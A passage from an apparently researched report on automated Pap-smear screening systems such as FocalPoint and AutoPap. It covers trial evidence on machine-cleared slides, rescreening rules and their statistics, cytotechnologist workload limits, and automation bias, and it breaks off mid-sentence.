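The exclusion also uses information that is not in the image. Jia and colleagues propose similar rules for COBIx, their bowel biopsy tool. A pathologist would read a transplant patient's biopsy if the doctor suspected graft-versus-host disease, which the software has not learned to recognise. A pathologist would also read any biopsy that the software classified as normal if the endoscopist had seen something abnormal.

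The FDA was therefore right to keep the machine from clearing high-risk slides, though these women's higher risk of disease is a better reason than the effect on the ranking.

The FDA's approval text, reproduced in the online archive PubAnnotation, excludes high-risk slides of both kinds, and so does BD's 2022 manual. Some users thought that the FDA had relaxed this exclusion in 2001, because the study supporting the use of SurePath slides had included high-risk ones. The exclusion means that laboratories save less labour than they hoped. In one laboratory that Titus describes, the machine would normally have cleared 23–24% of slides, but it cleared only about 18% when high-risk slides were excluded.

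## Were the slides the machine cleared really normal?

Almost all the slides the machine cleared were normal. In an English trial, ten of 4,569 cleared slides came from women diagnosed with serious precancer or cancer. To check cleared slides, researchers have either had people read them anyway or waited to see which women developed disease.

### Reading the cleared slides anyway

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial of slides from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester, most of them aged 25 to 64. The trial was publicly funded, and the machines' manufacturers had no part in running it or analysing the results.

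Screeners read about a third of the slides only by hand. They read the other two-thirds twice, first with a machine's help and then by hand. The screeners reading by hand did not know which slides had already been read with the machine. When a slide had two results, the worse one determined the woman's care.

Women with clearly abnormal cells went to colposcopy, where doctors could take a biopsy. Women with slight changes generally went only if they tested positive for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes virtually all cervical cancer. The main outcome was CIN2+, meaning moderate or severe precancer of the cervix, or cancer, confirmed in a tissue sample.

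Two machines took part, but only FocalPoint could clear slides. BD could not recover the rankings of about a tenth of the FocalPoint slides, which left 20,882. FocalPoint had cleared 22% of these. Ten of the 321 detected cases of CIN2+ (3.1%) were among the cleared slides. If FocalPoint had cleared the same number of slides at random, about 70 of the cases would have been among them.

| FocalPoint's ranking | Slides | CIN2+ cases | Cases per 1,000 slides | Cases per 1,000 routine slides |
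|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 4,569 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fifth of the rest | 3,474 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Fourth fifth | 3,303 | 18 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Middle fifth | 3,270 | 29 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Second fifth | 3,238 | 41 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| Highest fifth | 3,028 | 205 | 67.7 | 63.0 |

The ranking clearly works, but among routine slides, the group ranked just above the cleared one had about six times as many cases of CIN2+ per 1,000. If the machine had cleared that group too, it would have cleared 39% of routine slides instead of 22%, including eleven of the 222 CIN2+ cases instead of two.

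Eight of the ten cases among cleared slides came from non-routine samples, such as repeat tests after an abnormal result and samples from colposcopy clinics. The machine cleared 829 non-routine slides, so it missed nearly 10 cases per 1,000. This supports the American rule that a person must read high-risk slides. However, women at colposcopy clinics were examined whatever their slides showed, so doctors had a better chance of finding disease that both readings had missed. The difference in risk between routine and non-routine samples is therefore probably smaller than it appears here.

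Kitchener and colleagues conclude that clearing only routine slides would have missed less than 1% of CIN2+. That estimate rests on only two cases, so the true share could be about 3%.

Four of the ten women had severe precancer or worse, including one early invasive cancer. In the machine-assisted arm, a person also did a rapid review of the cleared slides but caught none of these four cases.

### Why clearing did well and assisted reading did not

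The trial's main result was that automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading, finding 608 cases of CIN2+ compared with 660. Kitchener and colleagues advised against introducing it, but they called the machine's clearing of slides "very reliable" and thought it deserved further consideration as a way to save staff time.

These conclusions are compatible because most of the loss occurred on slides the machines had not cleared. For those slides, the screener first examined only the fields of view the machine had chosen (ten with FocalPoint), and looked at the whole slide only if something in them seemed abnormal.

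On routine slides, assisted reading with FocalPoint was 10% less sensitive than manual reading, and even with the trial's other machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System, it was 8% less sensitive. Assisted reading with FocalPoint missed 31 routine cases of CIN2+ that manual reading found, but only two routine cases were among the cleared slides. Reviewers re-examined 61 of the cases that assisted reading had missed, and in 46 the chosen fields showed abnormal cells.

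A laboratory could therefore let FocalPoint clear slides and have people read all the others in full. In this trial, that would have missed at most ten of the 321 cases. It would also have saved less work than having screeners use the chosen fields, which let them read 60–80% more slides a day. Kitchener and colleagues calculated that clearing would still save money. Reading every slide by hand would be better value only if the health service was willing to pay £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+ it found.

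### Following the women afterwards

A person reading the cleared slides can miss the same disease the machine missed, so a Welsh study called CAESAR counted the disease that doctors found in later years. *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (Nuttall, Hillier and colleagues, 2019) compared 8,130 slides that FocalPoint had cleared with 93,473 that people had read in full and called negative. The slides came from four laboratories between 2006 and 2011. Nuttall (2018) gives the counts in *An evaluation of the quality improvement potential of computer assisted screening technology*, a presentation of his doctoral thesis.

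| Found later | After machine clearance | After a negative manual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Precancer within two years | 8 (98 per 100,000) | 198 (212 per 100,000) |
| Precancer within three years | 17 (209 per 100,000) | 345 (369 per 100,000) |
| Cancer within two years | 1 (12 per 100,000) | 10 (11 per 100,000) |
| Cancer within three years | 2 (25 per 100,000) | 21 (22 per 100,000) |

Precancer was about half as common after machine clearance as after manual clearance. Interval cancer, meaning cancer found between a normal result and the next screening round, occurred at a similar rate in both groups. But only two cancers were found after machine clearance, so the true three-year rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the manual rate to about four times as high. The study therefore provides very little evidence about cancer, the outcome screening is supposed to prevent.

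Both groups in the comparison also included only slides that had passed a quality-control check, in which a person looked over each slide quickly and found nothing abnormal. The comparison therefore did not test slides that nobody had read.

These checks removed a substantial amount of disease from the cleared group. In the first phase of the study, people checked 2,842 cleared slides and reported 78 as abnormal, though all but one had only borderline or mild changes. In the second phase, they reported 11 cleared slides as high-grade, and biopsies confirmed CIN2+ in nine of these women. Two years later, the machine's column contained another nine women with precancer or cancer. The manual group also had slides removed by this check, so it would be unfair to add the women found by the check to the machine's total alone. The results apply to a machine whose cleared slides are then checked by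 a person. England later used FocalPoint this way, whereas American laboratories could file cleared slides unread.

According to Nuttall, some staff seemed to distrust the technology and spent so long on the quick check that it almost became another full reading.

Fewer cases appeared afterwards among the slides the machine cleared, but this does not support Nuttall's claim, made in a thesis, that the machine's clearing was "demonstrably superior to manual primary screening". The two groups of slides were not equally difficult, because the machine had picked the slides that looked most normal, while the manual group included every kind of slide that people had called negative.

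Suppose that 0.2% of women with the easiest fifth of slides later turn out to have disease, and 0.45% of the other women do, however well someone reads their slides. If people read all the slides, the average rate among the women will be 0.4%. If a machine clears only the easiest fifth, the rate among the women it clears will be 0.2%, even if it is no better than a person at judging those slides.

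The study's other results are consistent with this explanation. Screeners judged 19,655 slides from the ten fields FocalPoint had chosen on each, and 0.38% of the women they came from had CIN2+ within two years, compared with 0.22% after manual reading. The machine cannot have cleared any of these slides, because FocalPoint provides no fields for a cleared slide. Looking at only ten fields probably explains some of the difference, but these slides were also harder than average.

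A fairer comparison would follow everyone who had a normal result from either method. Kitchener and colleagues summarise one such study, by Troni and colleagues, of about 33,600 women whose AutoPap or manual reading was normal. At the next screening test, CIN2+ was about equally common in both groups. This supports using the AutoPap as a whole, but the comparison does not separate out the slides that the machine cleared.

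### When clearing went wrong

Most of the 11 high-grade slides in CAESAR's second phase came from Llandudno, in north Wales. In December 2009 and January 2010, FocalPoint cleared as many as two or three of them in a single run. In the whole first phase it had cleared only one slide that people later reported as high-grade.

The investigation found that the machine was working to its specification. The staff had calibrated it once, on 250 slides, and used that calibration for all four laboratories. Two of the laboratories, including Llandudno, were seeing more high-grade disease than usual at the time. Nuttall thinks the extra abnormal slides pushed others down the ranking until some fell into the cleared group.

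The FDA had reportedly feared that high-risk slides would have the same effect. A threshold based on 250 slides from one period may not prevent it in a different laboratory or a later month. When the investigators turned clearing off and scanned the affected batches again, the fields the machine chose contained abnormal cells, even though it had scored the slides as safe to file.

BD then raised the initial calibration to 1,000 slides and added continuous checks. Nuttall reports that these changes went into the English guidance of 2013, which is why its calibration rules are strict. The laboratories discovered the fault only because people were still checking every cleared slide. If the laboratories had filed those slides unread, the first sign of it might have been women returning with disease years later.

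### Other studies of the lowest-scoring slides

Three smaller or less direct studies also found little serious disease among the slides the machine rated most normal, but all three relied mainly on people's reading of the slides.

Bulgaresi and colleagues studied the largest group of cleared slides, and Kitchener and colleagues also summarise the study. People rapidly reviewed 24,503 slides that the AutoPap had cleared and called 98.6% of them negative. In 31 cases they saw changes that suggested precancer or were at least suspicious. The investigators estimated a negative predictive value of 99.99%, but only about half of the women asked to have a repeat smear had one. A rapid review also misses more than a full reading, as the four serious cases in Manchester show.

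*Performance and Reproducibility of Gynecologic Cytology Interpretation Using the FocalPoint System* (Stein, Fregnani and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of FocalPoint on 10,165 slides at Barretos Cancer Hospital in Brazil. BD supplied collection kits and equipment, while the hospital designed the study and analysed the results. Human readers examined every slide. The 1,822 slides in the lowest-ranking fifth included no high-grade lesions or cancers, but eight had lesser or uncertain abnormalities. In five of those eight, the readers could not rule out a high-grade lesion.

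The diagnoses in this comparison came from the machine-assisted reading, so FocalPoint helped choose the cells used to judge its own ranking. Stein and colleagues also put 434 slides in a separate group because the machine either could not process them or ranked them lowest but provided no images. This group included seven high-grade lesions and two of the study's three cancers, both of which, Stein and colleagues report, the machine had ranked in the lowest fifth. The laboratory read these two slides in full because they had no images, so it found the cancers through a safeguard separate from the ranking.

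Vassilakos, Petignat and colleagues (2002), in *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, combined the AutoPap with HPV testing in Geneva. They divided 8,676 slides into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, which contained the cleared slides and those in the two lowest of the other five ranks. The low-scoring group made up 54% of the slides and included 55 of the 352 abnormal ones, but none with high-grade lesions or cancer.

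The HPV test was useful because it gave different information from the score. About 9% of women with low-scoring slides carried the virus, nearly the same share as among women with high-scoring slides. Among low-scoring slides, 8% were abnormal if the woman had the virus, compared with 0.4% if she did not. Vassilakos and colleagues proposed filing all low-scoring, HPV-negative slides, about half of the total, without further review.

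That is twice the American limit, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for clearing a quarter of the slides. The study tested only 909 unselected women for HPV and used their results to estimate the rate in the whole group. It also treated the laboratory's own reading of each slide as correct, without requiring a biopsy, so finding no high-grade disease means only that the laboratory's readers saw none.

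### Comparing the machine with human readers

In the two-reading arm of the Manchester trial, doctors found 707 cases of CIN2+. Manual reading had missed 47 of them, and assisted reading caught 31 of those. Both readings missed the other 16, which were found because the women had colposcopy for other reasons, such as follow-up of an earlier abnormality.

There were probably many more such cases. More than 43,000 women in this arm had two negative readings, and almost none of them had a colposcopy. When planning the trial, Kitchener and colleagues assumed that manual reading detects 79% of CIN2+. If so, the 660 cases found by manual reading imply a total of about 835, and nearly 130 women had undetected disease. The slides that FocalPoint cleared made up about 9% of this arm. If they also contained about 9% of the undetected cases, FocalPoint cleared roughly a dozen women with disease besides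 the ten already counted.

For a woman whose slide the machine has cleared, this would raise the risk of having CIN2+ from about 2 per 1,000 to about 5. The extra dozen cases don't count against replacing the human reader, because the people who read those slides missed them too. Compared with manual reading, machine clearing in Manchester added at most ten missed cases among 4,569 slides, and fewer if manual reading had also missed some of the ten.

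## Does rescreening a sample find what was missed?

Rescreening a random sample finds very little of what was missed. In the AutoPap trial, people re-read a random tenth of the slides that first readers had called negative, and recognised only about a quarter of the abnormal slides in that sample. When the machine chose the slides to re-read, people found seven times as many abnormal ones. But the machine chose only from slides that a person had already read, so this check did not cover the slides the machine had cleared.

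### The 10% rule

The rule that American laboratories must re-read at least 10% of their negative smears grew out of a scandal. In 1987 The Wall Street Journal blamed missed cervical cancers on overworked, poorly educated staff and weak quality control, and both houses of Congress held hearings the following spring. The CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997) says such coverage contributed to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

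In *42 USC 263a*, Congress told the health department to write criteria for rescreening but did not set the 10% figure. It gave three examples of slides to rescreen: a random selection of those called benign, those from high-risk groups, and a patient's earlier slides after an abnormal result. The department published its final regulations in February 1992, and most of them took effect that September, according to CDC.

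Under the present rule, the laboratory selects the slides at random from its whole caseload and includes some from women at higher risk. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist re-reads them before the laboratory reports the results. Under federal guidance, screeners should not know which slides the laboratory will pick. In New York, the 10% requirement applies to each cytotechnologist separately, according to the state's Wadsworth Center (2016), so a laboratory can't meet it by re-reading mostly one person's slides.

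A random tenth of the negative slides contains only about a tenth of the missed abnormal slides, so re-reading it protects few women directly, however carefully it is done. It might still show how often the laboratory misses abnormal slides. CDC illustrates the calculation with 1,000 slides. The first readers find 20 abnormal slides, and rescreening the other 980 turns up five more. The laboratory has therefore missed 5 of 25, a false-negative rate of 20%. A laboratory that re-reads only a tenth of its negative slides has to multiply the number of abnormal slides it finds in them by ten before calculating the rate. CDC treats a rate above 20% as a possible sign of trouble and puts the lowest rate that manual reading can achieve at about 5%.

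This calculation is correct only if the second reader finds everything that the first one missed.

### What the second readers missed

An ordinary laboratory can't tell how much its second readers miss, because nobody reads the slides a third time. But in the AutoPap trial, each slide also went through the other arm, so the investigators could see some of the abnormalities that rescreening had missed. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) used the trial's 25,124 slides to compare the two kinds of rescreening.

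| | Random manual rescreening | Machine-directed rescreening |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal slides found (ASCUS or worse) | 11 | 80 |
| Share of abnormal slides missed | 73% | 34% |
| Abnormal slides in the sample, implied by the rows above | about 41 | about 121 |
| Reduction in the laboratory's false-negative rate | less than 1% | 5.7% |
| Share missed, counting only low-grade lesions or worse | 100% | 58.8% |

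The directed rescreening sample held about three times as many abnormal slides as the random sample, partly because it was larger but mainly because the machine had ranked the slides. Readers also recognised 66% of the abnormal slides in the directed sample, compared with 27% in the random one. The machine probably ranks slides higher when they have many abnormal cells or obvious ones, and readers may look harder at a slide they know ranked high.

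Renshaw and colleagues report the benefit of directed rescreening as 5.7% in their results and as more than 25% in their conclusion. Both figures could be right if the first readers missed about 22% of abnormal slides, because a fall of 5.7 percentage points would then remove about a quarter of the misses. A miss rate of 22% also fits the statement that manual rescreening had more than three times the miss rate of the first reading.

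The AutoPap arm gained roughly five percentage points more from rescreening than the other arm did, which helps to explain why it found more abnormal slides.

The 73% figure rests on about 41 slides, so the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Most of these slides had only the mildest abnormality, on which experts often disagree. Random rescreening found no low-grade or more serious lesions, but there were few to find.

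The comparison favours NeoPath's product, and one of the three authors, Wilbur, had ties to the company. Renshaw declared no competing interests in a later paper on the same subject, *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), which cites other evidence that ordinary rescreening misses a lot. Most American laboratories that used rescreening to measure their own sensitivity reported figures well above 95%, but large blinded studies consistently found about 80%.

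A weak second reading would produce such a gap, because the reported false-negative rate leaves out slides that both readers miss. In CDC's example, the second reader found five missed slides. If that reader recognises only 27% of missed slides, the first readers must have missed about 19. The false-negative rate would then be 19 of 39, or nearly half, but the laboratory would report 20%.

### Whose mistakes did the AutoPap's second readings catch?

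According to *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology*, the 15% of slides that got a second reading in the trial were the highest-ranking of the roughly 75% that people had read. After the advisory panel's vote, The Dark Report described the plan differently, saying that 15% of the slides "in both groups" would be rescreened, which would include some that the machine had filed without anyone reading them.

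The trial report is almost certainly right that the slides for second review come from those people have already read. The FDA's terms, in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, refer to a "second manual review", and a slide cleared by the machine has not had a first manual review. The machine also clears only low-ranking slides, so the highest-ranking ones can't be among those it clears. Its successor, FocalPoint, also takes its second readings from slides that people have read.

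The second readings therefore check the human readers, not the machine. Human readers had misread the 80 abnormal slides in the trial. A laboratory could correct many such mistakes every month without learning anything about the quarter of slides that nobody had looked at.

The 10% rule doesn't cover cleared slides, because it applies to cases that qualified individuals have interpreted as negative, and no individual has interpreted a cleared slide. Taken literally, American rules required laboratories to recheck a sample of their cytotechnologists' negative slides but none of the machine's. In England and Wales, people gave every cleared slide a quick review.

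### Directed rescreening in Japan and the US military

A Japanese study, *A Multi-Institutional Feasibility Study on the Use of Automated Screening Systems*, tried directed rescreening with FocalPoint on 12,000 slides that laboratories had already reported as negative. The machine could process 9,826 of them. Cytotechnologists re-read the 1,496 slides that it ranked in the top 15%, and 117 proved abnormal, including 40 with high-grade lesions or worse.

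Readers found high-grade lesions in 2.7% of the slides they re-read. CDC expects fewer than 1% of randomly rescreened slides to show a lesion of any grade, so the ranking very probably selected slides that were more likely than average to contain a missed lesion. However, the machine rejected 18% of the slides as unsatisfactory, and a laboratory using it this way would need another check for those.

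The study reports a false-negative rate of 1.19%, but this is 117 divided by all 9,826 processed slides, not by all the diseased ones. It is a minimum for the share of negative slides that were abnormal, because the other 8,330 slides may have included more. Investigators have long confused this share with the false-negative rate. CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* notes that published rates for laboratories range from less than 1% to 93%, and that some investigators had calculated the percentage of negative smears that turned out to be abnormal.

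The US military's test of Papnet was much less encouraging. It found no precancer in 5,478 smears already called normal. According to O'Leary's *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears*, reviewers accepted 71% of the slides as negative based on Papnet's images alone.

The rest were examined under a microscope, 1,166 of them because Papnet's images showed no cells from the inner canal of the cervix. A sample should include these cells because most cervical cancers start where the canal meets the outer surface. The cells were present on 22% of these 1,166 slides, but Papnet had failed to show them.

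The reviewers found only five slides with ASCUS and one with the equivalent change in gland cells. Papnet took a third as long as a full manual rescreening, saving about two minutes a slide, but it cost much more. O'Leary and his colleagues concluded that the results gave little reason to think Papnet had any clinical value.

There may have been little for Papnet to find. Women in the military usually had a smear every year, and Alan Garber, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the study, told the Associated Press that such systems might be more cost-effective elsewhere. The investigators also thought that Papnet might be worth its cost in laboratories with more abnormal smears or less accurate technicians. But Papnet may also have left out abnormal cells, as it left out cells from the canal, or the reviewers may not have recognised them, so the fact that rescreening found almost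 nothing doesn't show that the laboratory had missed little.

### How much does a clean sample prove?

Checking cleared cases by sampling is subject to the same uncertainty. Suppose 2 in 1,000 cleared cases are diseased, and a laboratory has a person re-read 1,000 cleared cases chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one diseased case is $1 - 0.998^{1000}$, or 86%. If the person misses 73% of diseased cases, the chance of finding at least one is about 42%.

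In general, let $m$ be the miss rate among cleared cases, $r$ the share of diseased cases that the rescreener recognises, and $n$ the size of the sample. The chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - m r)^n$$

A perfect rescreener would need to read about 1,500 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. A rescreener who recognises 27% of diseased cases would need to read about 5,500.

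Suppose the laboratory re-reads 1,000 cleared cases and finds no disease. At the usual 95% confidence, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000 cleared cases if the rescreener is perfect, or 11 per 1,000 if the rescreener recognises 27% of diseased cases. If 10 in every 1,000 of all the programme's cases are diseased, the second limit would not rule out that the machine was clearing cases at random, since that would give a miss rate of about 10 per 1,000.

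The 73% figure may be too pessimistic for cleared cases. It comes from slides that a human reader had already misread, perhaps often because they held only a few abnormal cells or because blood obscured them. The rescreener is the first person to look at a cleared slide. If that person missed only 22% of diseased cases, as the first readers in the AutoPap trial seem to have done, the chance of finding a diseased case in the sample of 1,000 would be 79%. The true chance is probably between 42% and 79%, since the diseased slides that a machine clears are likely to be harder than average for people too.

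### Random and directed samples

A laboratory could improve its chances of finding missed disease by re-reading the cleared cases that scored closest to the threshold. Suppose that the software has cleared 25,000 cases, of which 50 are diseased. Twenty of these scored just below the threshold. The other 30 have a rare type of cancer that the software scores as entirely normal. The laboratory can re-read 2,500 cases, and the rescreener recognizes every diseased case they re-read.

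| | Random sample | Directed sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cases near the threshold found | 2 on average | 20 |
| Cases of the rare type found | 3 on average | 0 |
| Diseased cases per 1,000 re-read | 2 | 8 |

The directed sample finds four times as many diseased cases as a random sample, which is better for those patients. But it gives no usable estimate of the miss rate, which is 2 per 1,000. The rate in the directed sample, 8 per 1,000, is too high because the sample contains the cases the machine rated most suspicious. Dividing the 20 cases by all 25,000 gives 0.8 per 1,000, which is too low because nobody checked the rest. CDC makes the same distinction for laboratories. A focused review helps identify problems with particular staff or practices, but only random rescreening can be used to estimate a false-negative rate or compare laboratories.

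The directed sample also never includes the rare cancer, however often the laboratory repeats the sampling, because the same low scores that led the machine to clear these cases keep them out of the sample. The random sample includes three of these cancers on average, and three cases of the same unusual type might well prompt somebody to investigate.

Laboratories can select cases for rescreening without using the machine's score. Two of the examples that Congress gave in 1988 select them by a woman's risk or by a later abnormal result, and an HPV test, as used in Geneva, could also be used this way. A laboratory that can re-read only some of its cleared cases should therefore re-read both a random sample and a targeted group, preferably selected by something other than the score that cleared them.

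Re-reading old slides after a diagnosis can make the original readers look worse than they were unless the audit includes comparison slides. In a Polish audit, *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (2023), experts re-read 374 slides that had been reported as negative in women who later had invasive cervical cancer, and judged 54.6% of them abnormal. They also judged 23.9% abnormal among 830 comparison slides that screeners had reported as normal. Experts who are looking for mistakes may call too many slides abnormal, whereas routine rescreeners, who expect nearly every slide to be normal, miss most of the abnormalities.

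### Testing the second reader

Some laboratories measure how well their second readers perform. In rapid prescreening, one person looks at every slide for about a minute before another reads it in full without knowing the first result. The laboratory can then calculate what share of the slides found abnormal in the full reading were also caught in the quick look, and use that share to correct its estimate of what the full reading missed.

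Renshaw, Brimo and Auger used this method on 51,792 smears at McGill University's hospitals in Montreal. They estimated the laboratory's sensitivity at 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next, while the sensitivity of individual cytotechnologists ranged from 64% to 100%. These estimates may be somewhat high, because the slides a full reading misses are probably harder to recognise in a quick look than the ones it finds. When they wrote, laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom used the method, but American laboratories did not use it routinely.

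Wales had people take a second look, of about 60 seconds, at every slide that the first reader had called negative or inadequate. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that experts preferred this to fully re-reading 10% of the slides because studies had shown it to be as good at preventing missed cases. This is plausible, because people who re-read a random tenth and recognise 27% of the abnormal slides in it find less than 3% of everything the laboratory missed. A quick look at every slide does better if it finds at least 3%.

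At least two Welsh laboratories also added slides they knew were abnormal to those under review, to test whether the reviewers would notice. A laboratory could do the same with cases the machine has cleared. If the rescreener recognised 40 of 100 planted cases, the laboratory would multiply the number of real missed cases found in a random sample by 2.5 to estimate how many the sample contained. The planted cases would have to be as hard to recognise as those the machine wrongly clears, and a laboratory can collect such cases only by having people read cleared slides or by following up the patients.

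## What happens to the people who read the remaining cases?

After a machine clears the most normal-looking slides, people read a smaller pile that contains nearly all the disease. How well they read it matters more than the few diseased cases the machine clears. In the earlier example of a programme with 100,000 cases, the machine cleared a quarter of them, including 20 of the 1,000 diseased ones. If the readers' sensitivity fell by two percentage points, they would miss about 20 more of the other 980, doubling the number lost to the machine, while a two-point rise would make up for the machine's misses.

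### A higher share of disease

Clearing normal slides could help people read the rest more accurately, because they miss more disease when it is rare. In one experiment, cytologists in Boston and South Wales judged photographs of cells. The Boston group missed 17% of the abnormal photographs when half the photographs were abnormal, and 30% when only a few in a hundred were. In South Wales the figure rose from 27% to 42%.

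In similar experiments, non-experts also raised fewer false alarms when what they were looking for was rare, and lapses of attention did not explain the effect. People seem to demand stronger evidence of an abnormality when they seldom see one. If the AI clears normal slides, readers may therefore become more willing to call a slide abnormal, even a healthy one, without becoming more attentive.

Clearing a quarter of cases probably has a small benefit. In the example, it raises the share of remaining cases with disease from 10 to 13 per 1,000, a far smaller change than in the experiment. If every doubling of that share had the same effect, readers' miss rate would fall by one or two percentage points. They would still find 10 to 20 more cases of disease, roughly as many as the machine cleared. This is a guess based on photographs of cells, whereas people in a laboratory search whole slides.

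Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, warned a US advisory committee that readers may become worse at finding cervical disease as HPV vaccination makes it rarer. Clearing normal slides raises the share of disease among the slides that remain, so in a vaccinated population it might only restore the share that readers used to see.

### How many slides can one person read?

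Laboratories can lose any such gain by making people read faster. In the United States, the dispute over speed concerned image-guided reading, in which a person first looks only at the fields of view a machine has chosen. The FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System for this in 2003, with a daily maximum of 200 slides per person, and FocalPoint GS in 2008, with a maximum of 170.

The maximum for manual reading was 100 slides a day, and according to Birdsong even that limit was not based on robust data. Regulators introduced it after the scandal of 1987, when people in some laboratories were reading about 200 slides a day.

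Faison (2012) explains in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* how the manufacturers' trials produced the higher figures. The investigators recorded how many slides each cytotechnologist read and for how long. They left out days with less than four hours of reading and any data from cytotechnologists whose accuracy had fallen. They then took an hourly rate between the 85th and 90th percentiles and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

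The limits therefore reflect how many slides the fastest accurate readers might manage in a day if they never slowed down. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, point out that the highest average in the ThinPrep trial, 230 slides a day, was projected from the pace of someone who read for only 4.5 hours a day and actually read about 130 slides.

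The limits also depended on how many slides people had to read in full, which was 22% in the ThinPrep trial and 31% in the FocalPoint GS trial. The product instructions didn't make this clear, and laboratories could count each slide once, no matter how much of it the cytotechnologist had read. If half of 200 slides needed a full reading, those 100 would reach the legal maximum for manual work before anyone had looked at a field of view on the others.

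Inspectors found that laboratories were counting slides differently. In August 2009 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which enforces the laboratory rules, asked the FDA to clarify the policy, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. The FDA answered in July 2010 with *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist looks only at the fields of view, as one if they only read the full slide, and as one and a half if they do both. The total may not exceed 100 in a working day of at least eight hours.

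These weights are a simpler and stricter version of reading times that Faison derives from the ThinPrep trial: 1.35 minutes for the fields alone and 6.15 minutes for the fields and the whole slide. The same times also reproduce the FocalPoint GS limit of 170. Under the FDA's weights, if $f$ is the share of image-guided slides that a person also reads in full, the daily maximum is

$$N = \frac{100}{0.5 + f}$$

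| System and share read in full | Original maximum | Maximum since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep, 22% | 200 | 139 |
| FocalPoint GS, 31% | 170 | 123 |
| ThinPrep, 50% | 200, if each slide counted once | 100 |

The new method stopped laboratories from counting a full reading as no extra work, but it also gives busy readers a reason to avoid full readings. Someone who reads 25% of slides in full can take on up to 133 slides a day, and cutting that share to 20% raises the limit to 143.

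The remaining slides take longer to read on average, because the machine clears the quick ones. Suppose a fifth of a laboratory's slides need a full reading, and the machine clears a quarter of all slides, none of which need one. The share that needs a full reading then rises to 27%, and the daily maximum falls from 143 slides to 130. Clearing a quarter of the slides therefore saves only about 18% of the reading work. If a manager still expects the same number of slides per person, people will have to read faster.

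The FDA also stressed that the maximum was never a target, and that supervisors had failed to set the individual limits the law requires. Hologic, which makes the ThinPrep system, repeats both points in its instructions (2021).

### Accuracy above 100 slides a day

Elsheikh and colleagues tested how speed affected three cytotechnologists at a laboratory in Indianapolis, who read 9,667 smears with the ThinPrep system over eight weeks. The cytotechnologists first worked at their usual pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally towards a goal about 15% higher. Their colleagues re-read every slide.

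| | Usual pace | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides read in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Slides reported as high-grade | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| False-negative rate | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The fall in abnormal reports is too large to attribute to chance, but the changes in high-grade lesions and in the false-negative rate could be due to chance. Elsheikh and colleagues argue that the change in the false-negative rate becomes significant if one triples the number of missed slides, since rescreeners recognise only about 30% of them. There were probably more misses than were counted, but multiplying a small count by three doesn't make it stronger evidence.

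Many of the lost abnormal reports may also have been harmless. Most of the fall was in atypical cells, the mildest category, and the share of these results with a positive test for high-risk HPV rose from 48% to 59%. These percentages imply that about four-fifths of the lost atypical results were from women without high-risk HPV, whose risk of precancer is much lower.

More worryingly, the three cytotechnologists said in interviews afterwards that they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them read the whole slide. Two had used timers to keep up their pace. They sometimes could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. All three felt unable to work at that speed routinely. They also knew that colleagues would re-read everything, which may have made them less careful.

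Elsheikh later reported that Levi and colleagues had also found problems above 100 slides a day in a similar study of three cytotechnologists using FocalPoint GS. He co-authored both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

These studies counted every slide as one slide. Under the FDA's 2010 method, the 118.5 slides a day in Indianapolis count as 83, below the legal maximum of 100. According to Birdsong's *Statement before the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee* (2012), the American Society of Cytopathology recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's method, which equals 100 actual slides if people read a fifth of them in full.

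The recommendation would have changed little, since 59 of 67 laboratories in a New York survey already reported fewer than 70 slides a day. But the national maximum has stayed at 100. New York State's Wadsworth Center sets a limit of 80 and allows no exceptions. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists limits of 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the United Kingdom.

Newer equipment makes the question more pressing. Murphy and colleagues found that people reviewed a slide in 70 seconds with the Genius Digital Diagnostics system and 138 seconds with the ThinPrep system, and agreed with the final diagnosis about as often with either. Multiplying the faster pace by eight hours, the method used in the earlier trials, would give a limit of about 410 slides a day.

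Reading more slowly may not be enough if the work is dull. In the Manchester trial, most of the abnormalities that screeners missed in assisted reading were ones the machine had shown them. The screeners found assisted reading more monotonous than manual reading, and Kitchener and colleagues thought this could make them less vigilant.

### Following wrong advice

People may also follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested for it in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from software. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that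 direct DNA sequencing requires.

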